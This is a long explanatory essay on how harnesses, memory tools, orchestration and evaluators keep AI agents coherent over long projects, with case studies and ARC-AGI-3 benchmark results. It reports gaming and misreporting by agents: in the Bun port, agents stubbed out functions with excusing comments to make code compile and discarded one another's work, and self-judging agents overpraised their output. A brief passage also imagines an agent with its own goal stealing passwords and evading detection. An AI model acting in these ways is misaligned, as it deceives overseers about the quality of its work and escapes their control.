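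Anthropic provides a memory tool for developers who build their own agents. It lets the model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory called /memories. The developer's program carries out the model's commands, so the developer decides where the files are stored and can read them. When the tool is switched on, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to check the directory before doing anything else, to record its progress, and to assume that its context window may reset at any moment.

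When the model views the directory, it sees the names and sizes of the files and chooses which to open. It would probably notice a file called price_format.txt when it starts on the refund page, but it might miss the same rule in the middle of notes_3.txt. To protect against accidents, Anthropic recommends that developers make the command that creates a file fail if the file already exists, and make an edit fail if the text to be replaced appears more than once.

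Anthropic also suggests deleting files that the agent has not opened for a long time. This keeps the directory tidy, but it works better for facts the agent uses often than for those it rarely needs. For example, the theatre might have a rule about refunds for a cancelled season that the agent needs once in several years, and this approach would delete it before then.

Even a good tool depends on the model to choose well what to write down. Anthropic's Pokémon-playing agent is some evidence that models can. It kept counts over thousands of steps, such as how long it had been training one creature and how many levels that creature had gained. It also drew maps and recorded which attacks worked against which opponents, although nobody had told it how to organise its notes. After its context was reset, it read the notes and continued training that lasted for hours. But this is one agent in one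 game where progress is easy to count, and it doesn't show how well the same model would choose what to record in a project with vaguer goals.

### Finding an old record

Once the store is too large to read in full, the agent needs a way to find the right part. Keyword search returns every place where a word or phrase occurs. It suits program code, where names are exact. A search for "cents" finds the line "send the price in cents", but misses the related note "no decimal points in payments".

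Embedding search looks for similar meaning. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have lists that point in similar directions. The system prepares these lists in advance. When a query comes in, it makes a list for the query too and returns the passages with the highest similarity, often measured as

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

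where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a note at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 and one at (1, 0) has 0.6, so the first ranks higher.

This method could find the note about decimal points. But a simple version always returns its closest matches, even when none is relevant, and such near-misses are the kind of text that distracts a model most. The prepared lists can also go out of date. If the system last processed the payment code on Monday and the agent changes it on Tuesday, the search may return Monday's version.

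An agent that reads files on demand avoids that problem because it always opens the current version. It first checks file names, sizes and dates, then searches for keywords and opens whatever looks relevant. For a large file, it may read only the first or last lines. Anthropic points out that this is slower than searching a prepared store, and that an agent without good guidance can fill its context window with the results of unhelpful searches. Claude Code combines the two approaches by loading CLAUDE.md at the start and retrieving everything else on demand. Anthropic thinks retrieving more in advance may suit legal or financial work, where documents change less often.

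### Moving text in and out of the window

The idea of moving text between the context window and a larger store goes back to MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023. They borrowed it from operating systems, which move blocks of data called pages between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs can use more memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory.

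MemGPT's context window has a section of fixed instructions, a small section of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. As the queue nears its limit, the system warns the model, which can save what it wants to keep. When the queue overflows, the system replaces the oldest messages with a running summary. It keeps the full messages in a database that the model can search. Long lists of results arrive a page at a time so that one search does not fill the window. Like MemGPT, Inspect warns the model before compaction.

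When a program needs data that is on the disk, the hardware detects this and the operating system fetches the page automatically. The comparison with an operating system does not hold here, because a language model has no such mechanism. Something still in its context has to prompt it to look for stored information, as with the web shop's note in an unopened folder.

Several later designs also keep the full record separate from what the model sees. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes agents that see little context by default and use tools to request more. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's agent that keeps its old context window as a virtual file after compaction and can search it for details the summary left out.

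The method OpenAI introduced in Codex with GPT-6 Astra combines notes with a search of past context windows. In the theatre project, Astra might have noted only that the seat bug is still open. To fix it, Astra needs the exact test that revealed it, so it searches the first window for "same seat" and finds the test and its result from turn 60.

This kind of search turns some losses into delays, because the agent can recover text that its notes left out. Suppose that notes omit something essential at 10% of handovers, and that the agent notices the gap and finds the missing text in 80% of those cases. The loss falls to 2% of handovers, and the agent's reach, as defined above, rises from about 7 handovers to about 34. These numbers are invented, and the 80% is the most doubtful, because the agent has to notice a gap before it can search for the missing text. An agent that reads "seat bug still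 open" knows what to search for, but one that writes 12.50 into a refund page has no sign that anything is missing until the payment service rejects the refund. If the notes left out the ban on test emails, the first sign might be a customer's complaint.

Users received the new method of handling memory at the same time as a new model, so any improvement they noticed on long projects could have come from either.

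### What developers' accounts can establish

Anthropic released context editing and the memory tool in September 2025, along with internal results on a set of search tasks for agents. Context editing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and context editing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from context editing, which deletes text from the context, and the memory tool added about a further 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

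In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed because the context window was full. Deletion suits search because an agent reads many pages that it never needs again. A coding project, where early decisions constrain later work, might benefit less from deletion and more from notes.

These results at least separate the effects of different parts of the design. Most developers' accounts show that a complete system can work, but make it hard to tell how much each part contributed. Anthropic's November 2025 harness added at least six things: the initialising session, the set-up script, the feature list, the progress file, the git commits and the opening routine. Running the same model on the same tasks with each part removed in turn would take seven versions, including the full one, and testing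 every combination would take 64. Each version would need many runs, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Agreement among developers is weak evidence too. Anthropic observed in March 2026 that other developers had converged on similar ideas, including a method nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum" that uses scripts to keep an agent working. That may mean the ideas are good, but developers also read each other's posts. They may also be satisfied with a design they haven't tested hard. *Building an internal agent*, for example, reports satisfaction with its agent's compaction but adds that most of the company's tasks don't need a large context window.

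Zaninotto (2026) argues in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* that the lack of measurement is widespread in software development. He examined 246 open-source projects and 57 publications on harnesses for coding agents, and found that one comparison was about the only proper measurement anyone had made. In that comparison, the same model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, and success rates ranged from 68% to 88%.

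That range amounts to five tasks, and chance could produce it even if the best harness solved everything the worst one did plus five more. Two equally good harnesses that disagreed on five tasks would split them 5–0 one way or the other once in 16 comparisons. A gap that large is even more likely between the best and worst of eight harnesses.

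## How planners and orchestration divide long projects

Notes, retrieval and compaction keep one line of work going from one context window to the next. A harness can also divide a project among several agents, each with its own context window. Developers call this orchestration. The agents often run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the text they see, so orchestration, like the other techniques, is a change to the infrastructure around the model.

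A planner turns a short request into a specification and a list of tasks. Each worker takes one task in a fresh context window that holds only what the task needs. An evaluator tests what a worker has built and sends it back if it fails. Any of these agents may also give a question to a subagent, which works in a separate window and returns a short report. Anthropic's harness with the feature list already had a simple planner and workers, but each worker judged its own results.

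### What a subagent keeps out of the window

Suppose the theatre wants its agent to compare ten payment services, and each service has a manual of 30,000 tokens. If the agent reads them all itself, they add 300,000 tokens to a window that holds 200,000, so the harness has to compact the first manuals before the agent has seen the last. Instead, the agent could start ten subagents, send each one 300 tokens of instructions and receive a 700-token report from each. Its own window then grows by 10,000 tokens. Each subagent uses about 31,000 tokens of its own window, which the harness discards afterwards. The reading costs as much as before, but it no longer crowds out the main project. (These numbers are invented.)

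A subagent's report can lose details just as a summary can. A subagent comparing fees may leave out the rule about whole cents. But it has a specific question to answer, which helps it choose what to keep. The main agent can also leave out information the subagent needs. A subagent testing the checkout page will only receive the theatre's ban on test emails if the main agent includes it in the instructions.

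On Anthropic's internal set of research questions, a team in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query after another, and failed. Anthropic says such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, these teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and do less well on work with many interdependent parts, such as coding.

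### Why Anthropic added an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a later Anthropic harness with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Rajasekaran added the evaluator because agents that judged their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but poor judgement also hurt work with checkable results.

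A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. In Rajasekaran's early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. But he found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. He read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable to him.

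In this harness, the planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner leaves out technical details, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. The builder takes one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it agrees with the evaluator on what will count as finished, and they record this in a file. For one stage of a project, this agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and scores the result. If any score falls below its threshold, the builder gets the work back with a list of faults.

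Rajasekaran asked Opus 4.5 working alone and the full harness to each build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked fine at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game from a plan with 16 features, although he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The harness run cost over 20 times as much, enough for twenty attempts by the single agent. The comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of spending more on it, and it rests on one run of each, judged by the harness's designer.

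When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the feature-by-feature stages and moved the evaluator to the end. In a four-hour, $124 run that made a music program, the builder worked coherently for over two hours without those stages. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't work. In his view, an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone, and the set of such tasks changes with each model.

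### COMPASS and the overseer

An evaluator that tests only finished work can't stop an agent from spending hours on a hopeless approach. *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) adds an overseer that monitors the agent while it works. The paper appeared at ACL, a leading language technology conference, in July 2026.

The main agent searches, reads and reasons. An overseer, the Meta-Thinker, watches for loops, misused tools and signs that the task is finished, and can interrupt. A third agent, the Context Manager, then writes a fresh brief for the main agent from its saved notes, its recent work and the overseer's advice, including what has failed so far.

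The table shows the share of questions each harness answered correctly on the first attempt. All of them used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GAIA of tasks for a general assistant, and Humanity's Last Exam of difficult academic questions.

| Harness | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
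| One agent with search and browsing | 16.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| The same agent with added tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context | 29.8% | 63.1% | 28.4% |
| Best of three other divided designs | 31.8% | 65.5% | 28.6% |
| COMPASS | 35.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% |

COMPASS scored 18.6 points higher than the plain agent on BrowseComp. Giving a single agent the two functions as tools accounted for 13 of those points, and giving each function its own agent and context window added the other 5.6.

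Wan and colleagues also tested COMPASS on BrowseComp with one part removed at a time. It scored 26.4% without the Context Manager. Without the overseer, it scored 15.2%, slightly worse than the plain agent, and seldom gave up a failing approach. The second result may overstate the overseer's importance. The harness refreshes the main agent's context when the overseer intervenes, so removing the overseer may also have disabled much of the context management. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash as overseer, the score was 28.5%, so the design works better when the overseer has better judgement.

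These tasks are short compared with multi-day projects. The full system used about 185,000 tokens per question across its three agents, which would fit in one of the theatre agent's context windows.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Much longer projects have used the same roles. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Zig. He wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days of May 2026. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

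The harness was dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code, and Sumner ran about 50 workflows with it. A typical workflow takes a task from a list and gives it to one agent. Two other agents then review the work for faults, and a fourth corrects them. The reviewers see only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and are told to assume the change is wrong. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the code.

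No agent had to keep the whole project in its context. The Zig code was in 1,448 files, averaging about 370 lines, or roughly 4,000 tokens, each. To translate a file, an agent needed that file and the translation rules. The information that had to stay consistent for 11 days was mostly in the rulebook, the code and the lists of remaining errors.

Sumner supplied much of that consistency. He decided that the Rust version should follow the Zig version closely, and spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude. He then tried the process on three files. Within about two minutes of his starting all 1,448, agents began running git commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to excuse the workarounds. He told the reviewers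 to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and had Claude adjust the workflows when something went wrong.

The project also began with an excellent set of tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so they run equally well on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days and that none of the resulting code compiled. At one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped and assigned as tasks. After the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

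Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. People later found 19 faults that the port had introduced, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The new version is widely used, including in the released Claude Code program, where Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files.

The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says that in practice the alternative was not to do it. For the same reason, nobody ported Bun a second time with the same model and a simpler harness, or with the same workflows and an older model. The port shows what the model and orchestration together could do with close supervision, but not how much the orchestration contributed.

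### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic in February 2026, describes a project with far less orchestration. Sixteen agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor.

The project had no planner or lead agent. A short script started a new session each time one ended. The new agent read the project's progress files, chose what seemed the obvious next task and claimed it by saving a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim. In two weeks the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote 140 million tokens, an average of about 70,000 per session. The compiler came to 100,000 lines, could build Linux for three types of processor and cost just under $20,000.

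Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a person can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a script and a JSON file. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote checks based on open-source programs. When new features started to break old ones, he added automatic tests for every change. He also shortened the test output to save space in the context windows, and let agents run a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, since they would otherwise spend hours testing.

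The division of work stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each could take a different failing test or small program. Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down. Using different selections let them work on different bugs again.

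Carlini has tried the same project with each model in the Claude 4 series, which allows a rough comparison of models but not of harnesses. The earlier Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. He does not say whether the harness stayed the same. If it did, better models alone turned a project that nearly failed into one that mostly succeeded. A controlled comparison of two harnesses, with five runs each, would cost about $200,000 at the price of this run.

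Even Opus 4.6 seemed near its limit. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke working code, and Carlini tried hard but could not fully solve this. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code, and Willison quotes him as saying it resembles a "competent textbook implementation".

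### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes the division of work to its extreme. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading reasoning models almost always failed beyond five or six disks when asked for the whole list of moves.

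Their harness calls the model separately for each move. Each call contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness passes these to the next call and discards everything else, so history doesn't build up and fill the context window.

Since a single mistake would ruin the run, the harness takes a vote on each move. It keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It also throws out any reply that is very long or in the wrong format, because the model made more mistakes in those. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes go to one rival answer, then

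chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong, a system that takes a single answer per move has practically no chance of completing the whole puzzle. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

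The vote raises the odds of a right answer to the power k, while the check on handovers in the earlier model multiplied them by ten. If a vote with k = 3 worked on handovers that are good 90% of the time, the odds would go from 9 to 1 up to 729 to 1, and the reach from 7 handovers to about 506. But the vote counts identical answers, which models can give when asked for the next disk. Two summaries of a week's work will almost never match word for word, so another model would have to decide which summaries agree on everything that matters, and it could make mistakes too.

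Voting also works only if the model is right more often than not at every step. If it gets one step wrong 60% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In this run, most moves needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds.

Every prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model did not have to work it out. Meyerson and colleagues did this to study execution separately from what they call insight. They point out that models usually suggest this strategy themselves, but here the strategy, the size of each step and the short description of the position all came from people. The result matters for coherence because it shows that a cheap model can follow a known procedure for a million steps without drifting, but most long projects don't come with such a procedure.

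### When there is no reliable test or division

A project without tests may still have an original program to check against. Anthropic describes a second port, in which Mike Krieger moved a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. No test suite would run on both versions, so he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios through the old and new programs and compared the results. Claude then designed a broader set of tests and ran it for four nights, repairing what failed. Anthropic recommends checking that a port's tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken one.

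A new product has no original to compare it with, so evaluating it depends on somebody's judgement. For visual design, Anthropic's evaluator used four written criteria (overall quality, originality, craft and ease of use) and examples that Rajasekaran had scored. Its scores generally rose from round to round, yet he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The wording of the criteria also affected the results, and a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. For the music program, the evaluator could test the buttons but not hear the music. More rounds with such an evaluator bring the work closer to the criteria, which may differ from what the user wanted.

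Dividing a project can fail in a similar way. If the theatre's planner treats seating and payment as separate tasks, each worker can pass its own tests while two customers still buy the same seat, because the bug is in how the two parts interact. A later test of the whole site might catch it, but only if the test includes two customers clicking at once. For some projects, such as working out why ticket sales are falling, the useful tasks become clear only as the work goes on. Meyerson and colleagues call finding good divisions automatically an open question. An extended version of their system, in which agents vote on how to split a problem, has given promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

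This affects how suddenly orchestration could make agents more coherent. Anyone can copy the software, but people who know the particular project have mostly written the tests and divided the work. While that remains true, gains should arrive field by field, as Christiano expected. But models already do part of this work. Rajasekaran's planner divides a project from one sentence, and Claude wrote Krieger's tests. If models become good at this in unfamiliar fields, the gains could come in many fields at once.

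An agent pursuing its own goal would also need tests and a way to divide the work, but nobody would supply them. Some steps give clear feedback, such as whether a stolen password works. It is harder to test whether anyone has noticed the theft, and the agent might not find out until somebody shuts it down.

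## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with different memory

The ports and compilers described above each combined one model with one harness, so the model's contribution cannot be separated from the harness's. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like video games, allows a cleaner comparison. In 2026 OpenAI and the organisation behind the benchmark each ran a single model on the same games twice, changing what the harness kept from earlier turns.

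### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released the benchmark in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to learn by trial what each key does and what completes a level.

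Each ARC-AGI-3 game is designed to have at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player who has forgotten the rules from level 2 by level 5 has to relearn them, so the benchmark tests learning over many steps.

ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Successful players took a median of about eight minutes, so these tasks are very short by METR's measure, which counts human working time. They are still long for a model, because every turn adds at least one board of 4,096 cells and a game can take hundreds of turns. The results are therefore better evidence about learning across many steps than about work that would take a person days.

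ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play and study. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 others and keeps a further 55 for its competition.

### How the score punishes forgetting

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who finished that level. If people needed 20 actions and the agent needed 40, it scores 25%. If it doesn't finish the level, it scores 0. Thinking and note-taking are free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

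Later levels also count for more, with level 2 weighted twice as heavily as level 1, level 3 three times as heavily, and so on. In a game with six levels, an agent that finishes only the first can score at most 1/21, or about 5%, and one that finishes the first three at most 29%. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that keeps relearning the rules therefore wastes actions and may never reach the levels worth most.

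### OpenAI turns on two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness.

After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before replying. The model could still see its past actions and any short notes it had written alongside them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

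Suppose an agent clicks on a purple block and a wall on the other side of the board moves. In private, it concludes that purple blocks control walls, rules out two other explanations and decides which block to try next. Its visible reply is just the click. On the next turn, it can see the boards and the click, but it has to work out the connection again. It may reach a different conclusion this time and abandon a plan that was working. (This example is invented.)

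ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in June that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1", which left them almost nothing to refer back to on later turns. The original prompt had only implied that a reply would carry forward to the next turn, so ARC Prize rewrote it to state this explicitly.

The length limit was also tighter than it looks, because boards made up nearly all of the text and 175,000 characters hold at most 42 of them. If an agent takes 118 actions to finish a game, the early levels drop out of the text well before the end.

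OpenAI ran Sol on the 25 public games, first with the official harness and then with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and compaction replaces the dropping of old messages. With these settings, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

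According to OpenAI, the model thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and followed more coherent strategies because it could see its earlier ideas. Compaction preserved what the model had learned in a long game and left the window less full, which may have reduced context rot a little. The 38.3% reflects both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

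The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% nearly triples the score but doesn't mean the agent is three times as skilled. For an agent that finished every level with equal efficiency, it would mean going from 2.7 times the human number of actions to 1.6 times. Finishing more levels can also raise the score substantially. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first of six levels, and Sol finished all six with the new settings. This raised its maximum possible score on that game from about 5% to 100%.

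ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had explained the failures of slightly older models differently. It found that they most often saw correctly what an action did to one object but formed a wrong theory of the game. Both explanations can be true, because a model that loses its evidence is more likely to settle on a bad theory. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, spent about 490 actions on one level, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another. ARC Prize attributed this to a wrong subgoal, but an agent that cannot see which theories it has already rejected might do the same. Rerunning Opus 4.8 with its reasoning retained would help to distinguish the two causes. Poor memory was probably not Sol's only problem, since it still scored only 38.3% with both settings.

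### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score indicated. But in September ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself on the semi-private games, using GPT-6 Astra. The official harness, which ARC Prize called the Standard harness, gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter harness, uses the memory features that the model's provider designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

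ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
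| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The scores span about 3 points with the adapter and 45 points in the standard harness. At low effort, switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Extra thinking helped a lot when the model had to reconstruct the game each turn, but hardly at all when it could build on earlier work.

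The adapter also cost less at every level of effort, so extra spending can't explain its gain, though it might explain the gain from Anthropic's harness with an evaluator. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

The row for no reasoning fits OpenAI's account less well. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it reasons briefly in private and then loses the result. This explanation is a guess, and part of the difference may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs rather than averages.

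With reasoning turned off, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting disables private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, so the gain must have come from compaction or another difference in how it handles the history. Retained reasoning may therefore matter less for Astra than the combined result suggests. Testing each feature separately would settle this.

### What better models gained in the standard harness

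Much of the reporting compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's figure comes from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

That is still a large gain. The best score on the semi-private games was 0.50% in March 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% by the start of June, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in late July, about six weeks before Astra's 62.7%. Any one model could gain a lot from better memory, but newer models also scored much higher with the same harness.

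The test conditions varied slightly. ARC Prize changed the prompt in June but did not retest six earlier models, because doing so would have cost about $40,000. This probably matters little for the Claude models, since only GPT and Gemini had failed to think aloud under the old prompt. OpenAI's July account and ARC Prize's September account mention no further change, and both describe the same basic arrangement, in which visible notes carry forward and private reasoning does not. The rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is therefore probably due to the model.

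Some of the improvement may have come from the models' own use of memory. In its replays, Astra kept shorthand notes on where objects were, which controls moved them and which steps came next. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize had seen other models take similar notes, but found Astra's more precise and denser. Such notes can partly make up for a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

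Switching from Sol in the standard harness to Astra with the adapter, both at maximum effort, raises the score by about 91 points. How much of that gain is due to the model and how much to the harness depends on which changes first. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 36. In the reverse order, the harness would add only 25 points and the model about 66, if Sol's gain on the public games is a fair guide.

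Better memory helped Astra, the better model, more than it helped Sol. It closed 96% of the gap between Astra's score at maximum effort and 100%, compared with 29% of the gap for Sol. This fits the idea that a better model and a better harness multiply each other's effect, as in the calculation of an agent's reach. But the two comparisons used different games, and it is unclear which games are harder, because ARC Prize's original paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones and its current testing policy describes them as harder.

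Since October, several other models have reached or come close to the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list does not label the harness, and its entry for GPT-6 is the adapter score, so these figures can't be compared with the 62.7%. Many smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. The benchmark can still show whether better memory helps smaller models, but the strongest models have almost no room left to improve on it.

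### Harnesses built for the games

Other developers changed much more than memory. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 36.08% on the public games with Opus 4.6, which had scored 0.25% without the company's harness. The run with the harness finished 7 of the 25 games and 113 of 182 levels, and it cost $1,005, compared with $8,900 for the plain model. ARC Prize had not verified the result.

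Symbolica's harness uses the arrangement described earlier for reading ten payment manuals. An orchestrator that never interacts with the game directly sends out subagents, which play it and return short written summaries.

People disagreed about how general the harness is. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the Hacker News user lairv relayed the developers' statement that it was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI and co-founded ARC Prize, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. If the prompts include human-written advice about the games, part of the score comes from that advice.

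ARC Prize had seen this problem in its own tests. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness, built at Duke University, lets the model search its own history by running Python code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the boards well enough, but that a harness tuned on known games may not help with new ones. As an extreme case, ARC Prize released a "harness" that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game.

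Memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 score of 5.2% on the public games for OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games and equipped with both.

One near-perfect score claimed for Opus 5 needs particular caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its own 99.95% with the model's official 30.16% and attributes the difference to intelligence that goes unused without a harness. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, ran the test themselves. Their run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private one. The harness combined a searchable log of the game with shell and Python tools, a design it took from another harness called PRO-LONG, and the agent wrote 734 scripts. A script can,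 for example, search for the shortest path through a maze, which the plain model has to work out without running code, so the result reflects computation as well as memory.

The open-source entry that won ARC Prize's first milestone award in 2026 also let its model, the small Qwen 3.6 27B, write Python, but it dropped the oldest messages to keep playing. According to ARC Prize (2026), the harness turns the game state into Python variables. Dropping old messages may do less harm when a running program holds the current state. The entry's developers attributed their gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse.

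With good notes, a weaker model can also skip some of the learning. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. This score doesn't measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar game, but it suggests that on a long project, a strong model could work out how to do a task and write instructions for a cheaper model to follow.

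### Did the adapter add ability or restore memory?

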